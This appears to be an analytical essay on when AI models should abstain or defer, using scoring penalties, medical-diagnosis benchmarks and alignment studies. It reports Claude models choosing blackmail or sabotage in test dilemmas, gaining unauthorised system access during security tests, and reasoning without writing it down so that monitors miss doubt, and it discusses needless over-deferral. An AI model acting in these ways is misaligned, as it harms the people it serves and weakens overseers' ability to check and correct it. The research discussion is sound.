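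| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 4 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −2.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 |

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a deferral 0 and a wrong answer −4, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. Chow's rule gives the same threshold when the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for a deferral. DeepRare's 57 correct and 43 wrong answers per 100 patients would score 57 points if wrong answers were not penalized and −115 if they were. A system that never answered would score zero in both cases.

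Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this account when they tested one family of open models at successive stages of training. Abstention got worse after a stage that rewarded only verifiably correct results. But incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because on questions that lacked essential context, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage, when the models were learning to imitate example answers and were not yet rewarded for being right. The researchers suggest that those examples included too few questions with missing context.

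### Scoring and unfamiliar inputs

A penalty for errors helps only if the model's estimate of *p* is roughly right. In the earlier example, a classifier gave eczema a 95% probability, but the true chance was 66.5% because the patient might have had an unlisted disease. With a penalty of 4, the classifier's estimate implies an average gain of 0.75 points for answering, but it would lose 0.675 points on average. Kalai and colleagues list inputs that differ from the training data as a separate source of error, which a change in grading does not remove.

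Penalties could teach a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs if the training questions included enough of them. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and deferring scores 0. Suppose also that 1% of questions are unfamiliar and the model gets them all wrong, while it gets 95% of the rest right. A novelty detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar questions would save 0.01 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.038 points per question. If it also flagged 5% of the familiar ones, it would lose 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.037, so even a fairly good detector would barely raise the model's score. If 10% of the questions were unfamiliar, the saving would be 0.38 and the loss 0.034. Test designers would therefore have to include far more unfamiliar cases than occur in practice, or set a much higher penalty for getting them wrong.

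Rare facts cause errors even before a model is graded. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model fresh from its first stage of training will have an error rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate again. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, so it applies less well to a disease whose symptoms follow from a known mutation. False answers are also not inevitable, because later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know".

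### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Grading that doesn't penalize errors conflicts with this ranking because it scores no answer and a confident wrong answer the same. However, the ranking does not set how confident a model must be before it answers. Even a tiny penalty for errors would produce the same order, so a model could follow the ranking and still guess when it was only 10% confident.

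Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also says the models should express calibrated uncertainty and admit when they don't know something. It describes needless caution as a real downside.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations using grading criteria written by physicians. A model can gain points for asking about a missing symptom or sending someone to an emergency department, and lose points for harmful advice. In OpenAI's own results, models did better at emergency referrals than at seeking missing information, which fits their poor abstention on MediQ.

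The 2026 announcements for Anthropic's strongest models describe a different reason for handing over queries. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards send some queries to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, because Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could help an attacker. The safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that mistaken blocks are fewer but that some will continue. Under learning to defer, a query would never go to a recipient that is worse at the task and costs no less. Because these safeguards are meant to limit misuse, a high rate of hand-overs is not evidence that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

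### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to authority

The woman in Brussels needed her doctors to defer to a pathologist, who could recognise a lymphoma that they could not. But it was her decision whether to have chemotherapy, even though her oncologist knew more about it than she did.

An AI system can defer because someone else knows more or because someone else has the right to decide. In the first case, it should treat its own answer as doubtful and may do better to withhold it. When it defers only because the decision belongs to someone else, it can still give a confident recommendation, as long as it leaves the decision to that person.

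As models improve, deferring to whoever is more accurate and deferring to whoever is responsible can lead to different decisions. DeepRare outperformed specialists on average. If it were the better diagnostician for every patient, learning to defer would assign it every case. A hospital might still want a physician to make the final diagnosis, since the physician answers for the result and can discuss it with the patient. DeepRare should then hand over even the cases it would get right.

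Diagnosis benchmarks mainly test whether a model defers to those who know more. Anthropic's constitution also covers deferral to authority. Under it, when Claude's aims conflict, Claude should prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. The stated reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Whether a model defers appropriately in medical diagnosis is arguably evidence of how it would respond to outside correction in other settings. A classifier whose list of possible diagnoses omits lymphoma uses that same faulty list to assess how well eczema fits. Similarly, a model with flawed values would assess its own conduct by those values, and its conclusions could seem just as well supported. In both cases, the model's confidence is misleading and correction has to come from outside. If a model often dismissed findings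 that did not fit its diagnosis, there would be reason to doubt that it would give due weight to outside correction elsewhere.

The case against applying these results to general-purpose models seems stronger to me. A biopsy can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but no comparable test exists for values, so researchers cannot score a model's deference against an agreed answer. A model also gives up little by referring a patient, whereas oversight matters most when its goal conflicts with its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company attributes them partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Estimating their chance of success more accurately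 would not have helped the models recognise that they lacked permission.

Good medical deferral is therefore weak evidence that a model will respect human authority. A medical test could be more informative if it separated deference to knowledge from deference to authority. Researchers could give a model cases that it diagnoses better than the physician in charge, tell it that the physician decides, and let it order tests or change the record. A model that defers only to knowledge would have a reason to override the physician, while one that respects the physician's authority would state its disagreement and leave the physician's order in place.

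### Would deferral trained in medicine carry over?

Trained deferral may not transfer well to new cases, even within medicine. ConfiDx's flags for missing evidence appear to have been little better than random on diseases that its additional training didn't cover. The change from working with hospital notes to, say, managing a company's servers as an agent is much larger than the change from one disease to another.

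In the Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and it did not carry over well to situations where they used tools. By the same reasoning, a model that learned in chat to refer patients to specialists might not stop to ask before running a command.

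The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Far fewer of these were enough to bring misbehaviour close to zero, and they also improved results on a broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

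This suggests that deferral would carry over better if training explained why to defer. Many transcripts ending in "please see a dermatologist" might teach only that habit. The explanation also has to be the right one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on first. The same medical transcripts could therefore teach "defer to whoever knows more", "let people make important decisions" or "avoid blame for medical advice". All three produce the same referral, but a model that had learned the first would have no reason to defer once it outperformed its supervisor.

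For *Teaching Claude Why*, researchers generated some training examples with an instruction about deferring to human decisions and others with one about admitting uncertainty. The most effective instruction combined these ideas with openness and respect for rules, so researchers cannot tell from its success which reason mattered. They could separate the two by first training one model on documents that give limited knowledge as the reason to defer, and another on documents that give human authority as the reason. They would then train both on identical medical referrals and test them as agents on tasks where the models have more knowledge than the person in charge.

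Some alignment training carries over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these tests covered the same kinds of problems as the training, whereas carrying deferral from diagnosis to computer administration requires the model to recognise that two very different situations call for the same response. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how its training will shape alignment.

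Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If newer models write down less of their doubt, a monitor that checks their written reasoning for doubt will miss more of it.

### When more deferral makes nobody safer

Some researchers and users will object that a capable model that defers more often becomes less useful without becoming safer. The medical evidence supports this objection. One small model in MedAbstain abstained about as often when no fact was missing as when one was. Clinicians missed needed treatments as often after a deferral as after wrong advice. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, having several AI agents check one another increased abstention, but every arrangement that did so involved a trade-off with accuracy.

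Deferring to authority can also fail. It gives no protection if the person in charge wants to do harm or approves every request without reading it. People are more likely to stop reading requests if most of them are unnecessary.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions needs approval, and the agent recognises 95% of those actions while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will ask for approval about 54 times for each such action it catches. If each request takes a minute to review, catching one such action takes nearly an hour of someone's time, or nearly two hours if the reviewer overlooks half of them. That time is well spent if it stops an agent from deleting a hospital's patient records, but not if the worst outcome is a misnamed file. A developer could let the agent rename files freely and require approval for every permanent deletion, regardless of the agent's confidence.
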